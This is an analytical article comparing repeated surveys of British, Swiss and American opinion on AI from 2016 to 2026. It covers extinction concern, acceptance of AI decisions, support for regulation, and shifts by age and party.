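YouGov has repeated the 2016 question that let Britons pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. It has also asked whether the government should be making realistic contingency plans for each threat. The table combines figures from YouGov's articles on the early 2022 survey, the follow-up after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the 2023 survey.

| | September 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion, early 2022 | 31 May–1 June 2023 |
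|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely cause: nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Likely cause: climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| Likely cause: a pandemic | 27% | 30% | – | 29% |
| Likely cause: robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% |
| Government should plan for threats from robots or AI | 27% | 43% | – | 64% |

The samples were large enough to make the rise from 7% to 17% convincing. YouGov questioned 1,747 adults in January 2022, and two entries by Clive Field in a catalogue of British polls, *Anticipated timing of human extinction and its likely causes* and *Likelihood of various human extinction events*, list samples of 1,581 for 2016 and 2,076 for 2023. Without adjusting for weighting, the margin of error for the difference is only about 2 points. Figures as low as 5% or 7% in an online poll may partly reflect careless answers, but there is no obvious reason why careless answers naming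 AI would have become so much more common by 2023.

The timing of the change is less clear. Nine of the 15 months between the last two surveys came before ChatGPT's release. YouGov's 2023 fieldwork also began the day after the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement from AI researchers and company leaders that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Answers to this question can change sharply with the news. The share choosing nuclear war rose 18 points in little more than a month when Russia invaded Ukraine, then fell 6 points by mid-2023. Some of AI's 10-point gain may have been a similar reaction to news of the AI statement.

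Britons didn't become more likely to expect extinction itself. YouGov's *Survey Results* (2022) show that in January 2022, 9% thought a human extinction event was likely in their lifetime and 79% thought it unlikely. In 2023, YouGov put the share who thought it likely at 9–11%. The share naming AI as a likely cause could still rise from 7% to 17%, because someone who expects humanity to last another ten thousand years can name AI as one of the three most likely ways for it to end. The rise shows that more Britons considered AI one of the likeliest causes of extinction. It doesn't show that 17% expected AI to kill everyone, or that they thought catastrophe was any closer.

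### Contingency plans

Support for planning against threats from robots and AI rose by far more percentage points than the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction, and it began rising much earlier. Between 2016 and January 2022 it went up 16 points, the largest increase for any threat on YouGov's list, while the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction hardly changed. At that pace, about 3 points a year, support would have reached roughly 47% by June 2023. It reached 64%, so perhaps 17 of the 21 points gained after January 2022 were beyond the earlier trend.

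Wanting a contingency plan is a mild form of concern. Respondents give up nothing by supporting one, and they can reasonably want their government to prepare for things they think very unlikely. In January 2022, 57% of Britons wanted a plan for an asteroid strike and 15% wanted one for an alien invasion. By 2023, support for an AI plan was about as high as support for plans for asteroids (62%) and for volcanic eruptions and tsunamis (64%). It was still far below support for plans for nuclear threats, pandemics and climate change, all above 80%. Many Britons had apparently come to see AI as a hazard that a sensible government prepares for, a minority view in 2016.

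### A smaller change in the British government's tracker

Answers to a more general question changed much less. The British government's tracker survey asks people to rate AI's overall impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that the share giving a score of 3 or below rose from 20% in June and July 2022 to 25% in August 2023. Most people, 58%, gave a score from 4 to 7, and 14% gave 8 or above.

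The sample sizes suggest that only people who had heard of AI answered this question, and that group grew from 89% to 95% of those surveyed. Some of the increase may therefore come from people who had not heard of AI in 2022. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly all of them would have had to give a low score.

*What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of surveys from many countries, describes these 5 points as an increase in Britons who believe that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. But the tracker's respondents rated AI's overall impact, and a low rating is only a rough substitute for that belief. Both the tracker and Pew's surveys are consistent with the review's broader conclusion that Britons and Americans grew warier in this period.

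### Rising approval of AI text generation

Answers to one American question moved in the opposite direction. YouGov asked whether advances in AI-based text generation, the technology behind ChatGPT, would be good or bad for society. It surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on 24–27 January 2023 (*Daily Survey*, 2023) and 1,500 on 20–23 May (YouGov, 2023).

| | January 2023 | May 2023 |
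|---|---|---|
| Good for society | 13% | 19% |
| Neither good nor bad | 23% | 24% |
| Bad for society | 36% | 34% |
| Not sure | 28% | 23% |

The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is just under 5 points, so the 6-point rise in "good for society" answers is probably real, though its true size may be well above or below 6 points. The 2-point fall in "bad" answers could easily be due to chance. Most of the new approval seems to have come from people who had been unsure. Pessimists still outnumbered optimists by almost two to one in May.

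The increase was concentrated among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often. They made up about a quarter of adults in both polls, and the share of them who thought text generation would be good for society rose from 30% to 52%. That is enough to account for nearly all of the national increase, so approval among everyone else changed little. The frequent users in May weren't necessarily the same people as in January, so this doesn't show that using the tools made anyone more favorable toward them.

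These results are hard to reconcile fully with Pew's, in which the excited share fell from 15% to 10%. The difference in subject may explain part of the gap. A person can find a program for writing text useful and still dislike the spread of AI through daily life, which might bring to mind surveillance or lost jobs. Opinion could also have worsened between the polls, since YouGov's second came a week before the extinction statement and more than two months before Pew's August survey. YouGov didn't repeat its question that August, so its polls can't show whether this happened. Where the two pollsters conflict, Pew's result deserves more weight as a measure of national opinion, because its samples were random and about ten times as large, and because MITRE's surveys also found trust in AI falling.

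## Which specific judgements about AI changed after ChatGPT?

Pew's question measures a general feeling about AI, not what people think AI should be allowed to do. Researchers in Switzerland and the United States asked more specific questions before ChatGPT's launch and again in 2023. By then, people were less willing to let AI take part in important decisions and more likely to want it regulated and to see it as a threat. Their views on whether advanced AI should be developed at all showed much less sign of change.

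### Seven decisions in Switzerland

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults between 20 January and 12 February 2022, and 1,488 between 26 July and 22 August 2023. A survey company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers by those characteristics, education and political orientation. Both times, the researchers asked about seven decisions:

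- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability insurance premium from a person's claims history
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- diagnosing a patient from medical data
- choosing whom to interview for a job from their CVs
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. They also chose which of four levels of human involvement would be best for each one. The table shows the average answers across all seven decisions.

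| | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **If AI made the decision** | | |
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Neutral | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7% | 21.1% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Don't know | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| **Best way to decide** | | |
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
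| A human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The paper's abstract describes the first row as a rise from 23% to 30%. These figures are averages over seven decisions, so they don't mean that 30% of Swiss adults reject AI altogether, since someone who rules it out for releasing prisoners could still welcome it for spotting fake news.

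Opposition spread, with the two negative answers together rising from 47% to 52%, and some people who already disliked the idea may also have hardened their view. Average acceptance fell modestly, by just under 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of answers favouring humans deciding without any AI grew more, by 7.5 percentage points. Few people had wanted AI to decide alone even in 2022, so most of that growth came from a fall in support for humans and AI sharing the work. Two-thirds of answers in 2023 still favoured sharing it.

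Acceptance was lowest in both years for prisoner release, stopping therapy and hiring, but some of the clearest changes were in decisions with lower stakes. On a four-point scale of how much human control people wanted, the average rose by about a quarter of a point for both insurance premiums and loans. Men's acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount, meaning one too large to attribute to chance, only for loans, while women's did so for five of the seven decisions. Hiring was a partial exception to the trend, as slightly more people chose to let AI decide under human supervision. Baumann and colleagues count five decisions with a significant fall in overall acceptance in their text, but four in the caption to their main chart.

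### Wider gaps between groups

Baumann and colleagues also argue that existing differences between groups widened after ChatGPT. For medical diagnosis, for example, all three of the gaps they emphasise grew. Scores run from 1 to 5, and "general education" means compulsory schooling, a basic apprenticeship or similar.

| Average acceptance of AI making a diagnosis | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
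| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| General education | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 |

The education gap grew from 0.29 to 0.52 points, the language gap from almost nothing to 0.30, and the gender gap from 0.37 to 0.48. However, Baumann and colleagues mostly tested whether a gap existed in each year, and a gap can be statistically significant in 2023 but not in 2022 without having clearly widened. Their standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.3 to 0.4 points for the change in each gap, so chance could account for any of the three increases, and the evidence is weakest for gender.

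The evidence for a language gap in views on who should make medical decisions is much stronger. The share who wanted only humans to decide whether to stop a patient's therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers, a far larger difference than chance would usually produce. Baumann and colleagues suggest that French- and German-language media covered AI differently, but they didn't analyse the coverage.

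### Seventeen months and no comparison group

The Swiss researchers used weights when comparing the two years so that a change in the mix of respondents, such as more women or fewer graduates, wouldn't look like a change of opinion. They also corrected for the number of statistical tests. These adjustments strengthen the evidence that Swiss opinion changed, but they don't separate the effect of ChatGPT from everything else that happened between the two surveys.

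A second set of models predicts each person's average acceptance across the seven decisions from gender, education, language, digital skills, age and political orientation together. In these models, women's acceptance wasn't significantly lower than men's in either year. The group gaps for individual decisions come from models that include only one characteristic at a time, so part of the education gap might be due to differences in age or digital skills.

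To isolate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare people it reached with similar people it didn't. Switzerland had almost no such comparison group by summer 2023, when 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. The first survey ended more than nine months before the launch, and the second began almost eight months after it. AI's share of Swiss news coverage also roughly tripled. Baumann and colleagues think that reports of chatbots' errors and biases probably made people more sceptical, but acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the cause.

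If ChatGPT was responsible for the changes, it affected judgements about very different technology, since none of the seven decisions involves a chatbot. The questionnaire's examples of AI included self-driving cars, facial recognition and Amazon's recommendations, and its instructions were not to think of machines that surpass human intelligence. People may have revised their view of AI in general after encountering ChatGPT. They may also have pictured a different kind of system when asked about AI in 2023, despite the instructions.

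### Support for managing and regulating AI

Americans also came to agree more strongly that AI "requires careful management". *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, asked 4,000 Americans a question that the Center for the Governance of AI had asked 2,000 in 2018. The share who agreed rose from 83% to 91%, and the share who "totally" agreed rose more, from 52% to 71%. "Don't know" answers fell by 6 points, which matches most of the 8-point rise in agreement, so it seems that few people who had disagreed changed their minds.

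In 2018, the researchers randomly varied whether the statement referred to AI, robots or both. The results published by GovAI show no significant difference between the versions, so a change of version is unlikely to explain the increase. Dreksler and colleagues point out that the statement invites agreement, since almost any powerful technology requires careful management, but this affects the 91% figure more than the change since 2018.

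The institute published the 2023 figures in April of that year as preliminary results. The full report was to include a separate analysis of 775 people who had also answered in 2018.

Much of the increase may also have come before ChatGPT. The American interviews took place between 17 January and 8 February 2023, almost five years after the previous survey, when about half the country had still heard nothing about the chatbot. British support for contingency plans against AI had risen well before the launch. In Europe, the share who totally agreed rose from 53% in 2017 to 68% in early 2023, although the earlier survey covered more countries and asked about AI and robots together.

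The evidence for a more recent change is better among local politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022, and a separate sample of 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Given the sample sizes, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, without accounting for weighting.

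Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, whose support could rise less because it started higher. Republicans made up slightly more of the second sample, which should have lowered overall support, so a change in the party mix can't explain the increase. Other differences between the officials who chose to take part each year might explain some of it. The officials were mostly white men in late middle age or older, so their views are a poor guide to public opinion.

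### What officials expected from AI

The officials' more specific answers are harder to interpret. Hatz and colleagues asked about 17 possible effects of AI between 2025 and 2050, including fewer jobs and more misinformation, and about 15 policies, such as a tax on companies' use of robots. In their main analysis, they found no significant change in the answers to any of these questions. They conclude that expectations about AI's effects don't appear to have shifted after ChatGPT.

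That conclusion seems too strong. To keep the survey short, the researchers showed each official only some of the questions, so they had much less data on each effect or policy than on regulation in general. Most estimates of AI's effects shifted toward pessimism in both parties. Expectations for local jobs, for example, worsened by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, a change that was statistically significant until the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also counted "don't know" as a neutral answer. When they instead estimated what those officials might have answered, expectations of AI's benefits were significantly lower in 2023, and expectations of harm to the country were significantly higher.

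Surveyed officials were also more pessimistic in 2023 than in 2022 about AI's overall effect on the United States between the time of the survey and 2100. In 2022, 37% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. In 2023, the figures were 22% and 55%.

Opinion on specific policies seems to have changed less. Most of the estimated changes were small, but the study had so few answers per policy that it could have missed moderate changes. A Republican official could easily have decided that AI should be regulated without becoming more favorable to a robot tax or a universal basic income.

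### Capability, threat and rights

Sociologist Jason Jones and computer scientist Steven Skiena surveyed nearly 500 American adults about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in March 2021, and another group of about the same size in April 2023. They described AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task a human can. According to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024), respondents in 2023 believed more strongly that AGI was possible and were more strongly opposed to giving it the same rights as a human being. Opinion on whether to build AGI didn't change significantly, and both groups weakly favoured building it.

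However, Jones and Skiena recruited the two groups differently. Google closed the survey service they had used in 2021, so they switched to Prolific, an opt-in panel. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) gave the same questionnaire to 1,510 Prolific users and a national sample of 1,099 Americans. The Prolific users were more likely to have had a conversation with an AI or robot (64% against 29%) and to think that AI could become sentient, meaning able to have feelings or experiences (41% against 35%). They also showed less moral concern for AI.

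Those differences are in the same direction as the changes Jones and Skiena found, so switching to Prolific might have produced much of the apparent shift even if nobody changed their mind. It's impossible to be sure, because the later comparison didn't include Google's service. The result on whether machines can match human intellect is still plausible, since ChatGPT gave people an obvious reason to raise their estimate, but the result on rights is weaker.

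The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies the moral status of animals and AI, provides a better comparison. It surveyed 1,232 Americans in late 2021 and 1,169 in spring 2023, using almost identical methods. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, compared 93 measures and found significant changes in nine, after correcting for the number of tests. Americans in 2023 felt more threatened by AI and thought sentient AI was more likely within the next hundred years. They also attributed more mental capacity to existing systems, particularly the ability to think analytically.

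On moral concern, the AIMS results differ from Jones and Skiena's. Concern for robots designed as animal-like companions rose significantly. Support for policies to protect the welfare of sentient AIs and agreement that they deserve respect both fell, but not significantly. Pauketat and colleagues speculate that greater attention to AI's dangers might reduce people's sympathy for it, but they leave that question to later surveys. Even after the fall, 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect, while only 38% favoured legal rights for them. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how much they asked people to grant, since giving AI the same rights as a human being is a far bigger concession than agreeing that it deserves respect.

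Sentience Institute's publicity piece, *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, states that support for banning sentience-related technology rose significantly and that people expected sentient AI significantly sooner. In the institute's report, neither change was significant after correction. The report describes opinion in 2023 as "largely consistent" with opinion in 2021. Each comparison had a margin of error of about 4 points, however, so the survey could have missed many small shifts.

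### Limits on AI, or a halt to it?

All of these surveys are consistent with people becoming warier of what AI can do and more eager to keep humans in charge of it. They differ on whether people wanted to stop AI's development. Jones and Skiena found weak support for building AGI in both years, while in 2021 a majority in the AIMS survey already supported a ban on developing sentient AI.

A person can hold both views, because a machine might match human intellect without having feelings. But the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey also found 63% support in 2023 for banning general AI that is smarter than humans, which is much harder to reconcile with Jones and Skiena's result. The question format probably explains part of the conflict. AIMS respondents rate their agreement with a statement, which may encourage them to agree. The published percentages also exclude anyone who chose "no opinion",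 so the majorities are larger than they would be as shares of all respondents.

Support for a ban on developing sentient AI seems to have grown gradually. Pauketat and colleagues report 58% support in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. Each 4-point increase is about as large as the margin of error, but the 8-point rise over three years is clearer. Support rose as much in the second interval as in the first, which included ChatGPT's launch. This suggests a steady trend more than a sudden reaction, though three surveys are too few to be sure.

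The most promising frequent survey of support for AI development ended in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, which was too early to show whether support dipped after the launch. Jones and Skiena asked Americans every week whether they supported or opposed developing AI. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) reports that the average response stayed on the supportive side of neutral in all 82 weekly surveys. The average was again supportive when Jones began a daily survey in April 2024. But the new question asked about "further development" and used a scale of agreement, so the two series can't show how much support changed in between.

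## What has happened to American opinion since 2023, and whose views changed?

The share of Americans who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has hardly changed since it jumped after ChatGPT's launch. Other pollsters found bigger swings over the same three years. Large shifts by age also offset each other in Pew's total, with young adults becoming more concerned and people aged 50 to 64 becoming less so.

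### The repeated questions side by side

The table compares seven American series. Pew's wording comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) gives the pollster's first two results, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third. RMG Research polls registered voters for Napolitan News Service, whose *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) lists all three results. YouGov has two series. For the one on AI's effects on society, YouGov (2025) has the results and YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) has the wording. YouGov (2023) began the other, on extinction, with an unusually large poll of 20,810 adults.

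Words in quotation marks are the pollster's own.

| Pollster | Sample | Question | Middle answer? | Share giving the negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Random panel | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more concerned or more excited | Yes | 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley University | Random | Whether AI does more harm than good | Yes | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
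| Quinnipiac | Random, by telephone | "Do you think AI will do more good than harm", or the reverse, in daily life? | No | 44% (Apr 2025), 55% (Mar 2026), 53% (Sept 2026) |
| RMG Research | Online with quotas, registered voters | Are "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT good for America or bad for America?" | Yes | 34% (June 2023), 28% (July 2025), 40% (Dec 2025) |
| YouGov, society | Opt-in panel | "Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?" | Yes | 34% (Dec 2024), 40% (Mar 2025), 41% (Apr 2025), 47% (June 2025) |
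| YouGov, extinction | Opt-in panel | Concern over "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | No | 46% (Apr 2023), 43% (Nov 2023), 37% (Mar 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| Annenberg | Random panel | Whether "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" negative over ten years | Yes | 42% (Feb–Mar 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

The series are more consistent in direction than they seem. All four that began in 2023 were lower at some point in 2025 than at their start, though Pew's fall of 2 points could be chance. Between 2025 and 2026, Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures rose by 8 and 11 points, and Pew's by 2, again within the margin of error. RMG's rose by 12 points in the second half of 2025 alone. These results suggest that American opinion of AI became somewhat less negative after 2023 and more negative again during 2025. The much larger swing in some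 surveys than in Pew's still needs explaining.

YouGov's society series had already risen 13 points from its December 2024 level by June 2025. That is more than twice the margin of error for the difference, if the December poll was about as large as the June one. The extinction series rose 6 points between March and June 2025, only just outside the margin of error.

### Why some series swing more than others

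A middle answer can hide small changes of opinion. Someone who leans slightly toward worry can become a bit more worried and still tell Pew that they feel both equally. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, so the same small change may move a person from "more good" to "more harm", or from no opinion to one of the two. The share giving Quinnipiac no opinion fell from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026, while the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points. Up to 7 of the 11 points that "more harm" gained may therefore have come from people who had been undecided a year earlier.

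But offering a middle answer can't fully explain the difference between the two polls, because Gallup offers one too. Gallup's was chosen by 52% of respondents in 2026, compared with 37% for Pew's, yet the share of Gallup's respondents giving a negative answer still fell by 9 points and then rose by 8. Both pollsters use random samples, so sample type doesn't explain the difference either.

The remaining possible explanation is that the two polls ask about different things. Pew asks how the spread of AI makes people feel, while Gallup asks them to judge its effects. A person might stay uneasy about AI but change their mind about whether it does more harm than good as news about it gets better or worse. This is plausible, but checking it would require asking the same people both questions at several dates. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found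 mixed evidence on trends and noted that many people express positive and negative feelings at once. People with mixed feelings are the most likely to answer differently when the question changes.

The subject of the question matters even more when comparing RMG and YouGov. At the end of June 2025, 47% of YouGov's respondents expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Less than four weeks later, only 28% of RMG's said that AI programs like ChatGPT were bad for America. RMG asked whether a product that many people find useful is good or bad now, while YouGov asked about everything AI might do to society in the future. Americans had also warmed slightly to AI text generation in early 2023 while Pew's broader measure of concern about AI was rising, so this wouldn't be the first time that opinions of chatbots and of AI in general diverged.

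RMG's results also look more dramatic than they are because the firm reports a net rating, the share saying "good" minus the share saying "bad". Each person who switches from "good" to "bad" counts twice, since the first share falls and the second rises. The net rating went from +1 in June 2023 to +20 in July 2025, then back to +1 in December as "bad" rose 12 points and "good" fell 7. That 19-point drop is still far too large to be chance. With 1,000 people in each poll, the margin of error is nearly 8 points for a change in the net and about 4 for a change in either share.

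Although net opinion returned to +1, more voters had taken a side. In June 2023, 35% of voters said "good" and 34% said "bad", while 31% were neutral or unsure. By December 2025, "good" and "bad" had each gained 6 points, to 41% and 40%, and only about a fifth of voters were neutral or unsure.

### More capable, and no more welcome

Gallup's surveys also asked how well AI does particular tasks compared with people. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as a person, not better. Americans had noticed some of the improvement in AI, but their view of its overall effect barely changed, with the share who thought it did more harm than good going from 40% to 39%.

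The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who said that AI affected their day-to-day life "a lot" didn't rise either. It was 21% in both April 2025 and March 2026, and the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was about the same (47% and 45%). But their views of where AI was heading and who was in charge did change. The share expecting more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and the share who thought that the people leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. This last rise of 10 points was close to the 8-point fall in the share who said they didn't know enough to judge.

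### The same people four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a panel of people in February and March 2026 and re-interviewed 1,241 of them (93%) in June and July. Its data therefore show how individual people's views changed, which the other pollsters' published totals don't.

The share expecting a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 7.2 to a rise of 2.4. That calculation treats the two waves as separate samples. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center averaged the changes in each person's own answers, it found a fall of 1.4 points, with a range from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. This range is narrower because people who were gloomier than average in spring usually still were in summer, and comparing people with themselves removes those differences between people. Neither calculation shows a sign of a shift in opinion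 between the two waves.

Individual answers were less stable than the total. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. Some people must have moved in each direction. Many of them probably picked "somewhat negative" one month and "equal" another because they were never sure, rather than because they had changed their minds. Two survey waves can't separate genuine change from this wavering, but a third would help.

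Opinion of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, moved much more. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and comparing each person's answers over time gives a similar increase of 12.5 points. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The question asks about construction "in your area" and doesn't mention AI, so some of the new opponents may have been thinking of electricity bills or noise. Over the same four months, the same people did not become any more negative about AI's impact on the country.

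### The young became more concerned, the middle-aged less

The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

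Every age group became much more concerned between 2022 and 2023. After 2023, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, while it changed by 3 points or less among those aged 30 to 49 and those 65 or older. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, a third are 30 to 49, and the two older groups are each a little under a quarter. Weighted by those shares, the two younger groups added about 3.6 points to the national figure and the two older groups subtracted about 3.4.

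Both large changes are very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only a tenth of Pew's respondents were under 30, the margin of error for that group's change since 2023 would be only about 6 points, before accounting for weighting. The fall among people aged 50 to 64 is also convincing because it continued through three surveys in a row.

Age groups also change membership. By 2026, people who were 27 to 29 in 2023 had left the youngest group and people who had been too young for the survey had joined it, so roughly a quarter of the group was new. For turnover alone to raise concern by 13 points, the newcomers would have to be about 52 points more concerned than the people they replaced, which isn't credible. Most of the rise must have come from people who stayed in the group and changed their minds.

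Gallup asked a different question and found almost the same pattern as Pew among adults under 30. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share who had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

Gallup and Pew report conflicting trends among older adults. Gallup reports that negative views of AI increased in every age group, while Pew's figure for people aged 50 to 64 fell again in 2026. The difference between a feeling and a judgement might again be part of the explanation. Or the group's views may have started to reverse between Gallup's 2026 survey in May and Pew's in late June, though that is a short time for opinion to change.

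Which generation is most negative depends on the question. In Pew's June 2026 survey, people aged 65 and over were the most concerned, at 59%. In Annenberg's survey, which began the same month, they were the least likely to expect a negative impact on the country, at 30%, compared with 47% of under-30s. Older people may dislike having AI in their daily lives without thinking that it will damage the United States. "Don't know" answers explain little of the age gap in Annenberg's survey, because 12% of the oldest group and 9% of the youngest gave that answer.

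Pew and Gallup both link young adults' change of view to worries about jobs, which rose at the same time. This explanation is plausible, since people early in their careers have more to lose than retired people do. But neither pollster tested it, for example by checking whether the people who became more worried about work were also the ones who turned against AI.

### Republicans and Democrats trade places

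When Pew first asked in 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The gap was about 15 points in both 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew (2025). *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that it had vanished by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

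Democrats' concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Republicans' concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Because thousands of people from each party responded, both changes since 2023 are larger than chance would normally produce. They largely cancelled out, and the national figure fell by only 2 points.

By 2026, Democrats were more negative about AI than Republicans on several measures. In Annenberg's spring survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. In summer, the figures were 41% and 36%. Given the number of people surveyed in each party, these gaps could be due to chance. The gap on regulation is much clearer. In summer, 80% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans. Although Republicans had become less concerned about AI in daily life, most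 still held this view in both spring (53%) and summer.

### Liberals and the end of humanity

A larger divide has opened between liberals and conservatives over the risk of human extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI wiping out humanity. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

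A 19-point rise among liberals would be convincing even if each poll included only 300 of them, because the margin of error for the change would be about 8 points before weighting. Conservatives' views may not have changed. If liberals make up about a quarter of American adults, their change alone would raise the national figure by nearly 5 points.

National concern about extinction, measured with the same question, fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, according to YouGov (2023), and reached 37% in March 2025 before it began to recover. Some of the liberals' increase must therefore have come late, unless moderates or conservatives became much less worried for a time while liberals became more worried.

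Pew and YouGov both found that the left has become more worried about AI, but their results differ on the right. Pew found that concern about AI in daily life fell among Republicans, while YouGov found that fear of extinction from AI stayed level among conservatives. Combining these results into a single story of partisan reversal is somewhat imprecise, because the pollsters asked about different worries, and one grouped people by party and the other by ideology.

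Some of the difference may reflect Democrats becoming gloomier about technology in general, or about the future, rather than about AI in particular. When YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, without saying which one, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. The partisan gap was wider still in a poll taken around the public warnings of September 2026, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

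### Untested explanations for the reversal

The most common explanation is the change of president. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promoting AI and removing restrictions on it, and Americans often judge a policy by who is behind it. The Washington Times (2026) makes this connection in an article on the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of companies' reputations. Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, but in 2026 Democrats viewed them far less favourably than Republicans did.

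Trust in government has followed the presidency in a similar way. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. But 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do it, so they weren't sceptical of AI regulation as such. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey, describes this partisan gap as a change from earlier surveys. If Democrats think nobody competent is supervising AI, they have a reason to worry about it more, while Republicans' greater trust gives them a reason to worry less.

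The timing of Trump's return to the presidency fits only part of the reversal. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and by only 5 in the next two years. Most of their increase therefore came before his return and needs another cause, perhaps whatever raised concern in every age group after ChatGPT. His return is a more plausible cause of the Republicans' 9-point fall, though that fall could have begun at any time after August 2023.

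The Axios Harris poll also casts doubt on the idea that Democrats turned against AI across the board. In that poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans. People can grow fonder of the tools and still dislike the companies that make them. They are also poor at remembering what they used to think, so these self-reported changes may be inaccurate.

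Another possibility is that people changed parties more than they changed their opinions of AI. Pew sorts people by the party they favour at the time of the survey. If voters who were relaxed about AI moved toward the Republicans before the 2024 election, Republican concern would have fallen and Democratic concern risen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Many voters would have had to move to produce 9 points this way, so this is unlikely to be the main cause. Pew could check this in its panel.

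The one statistical test of whether political alignment predicts overall concern about AI found no significant effect. Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better decision-making, ran the test as part of a model that predicted people's concern from their characteristics. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Only being a woman and being spiritual had more than a negligible effect on overall concern, and the whole model explained 8% of the variation.

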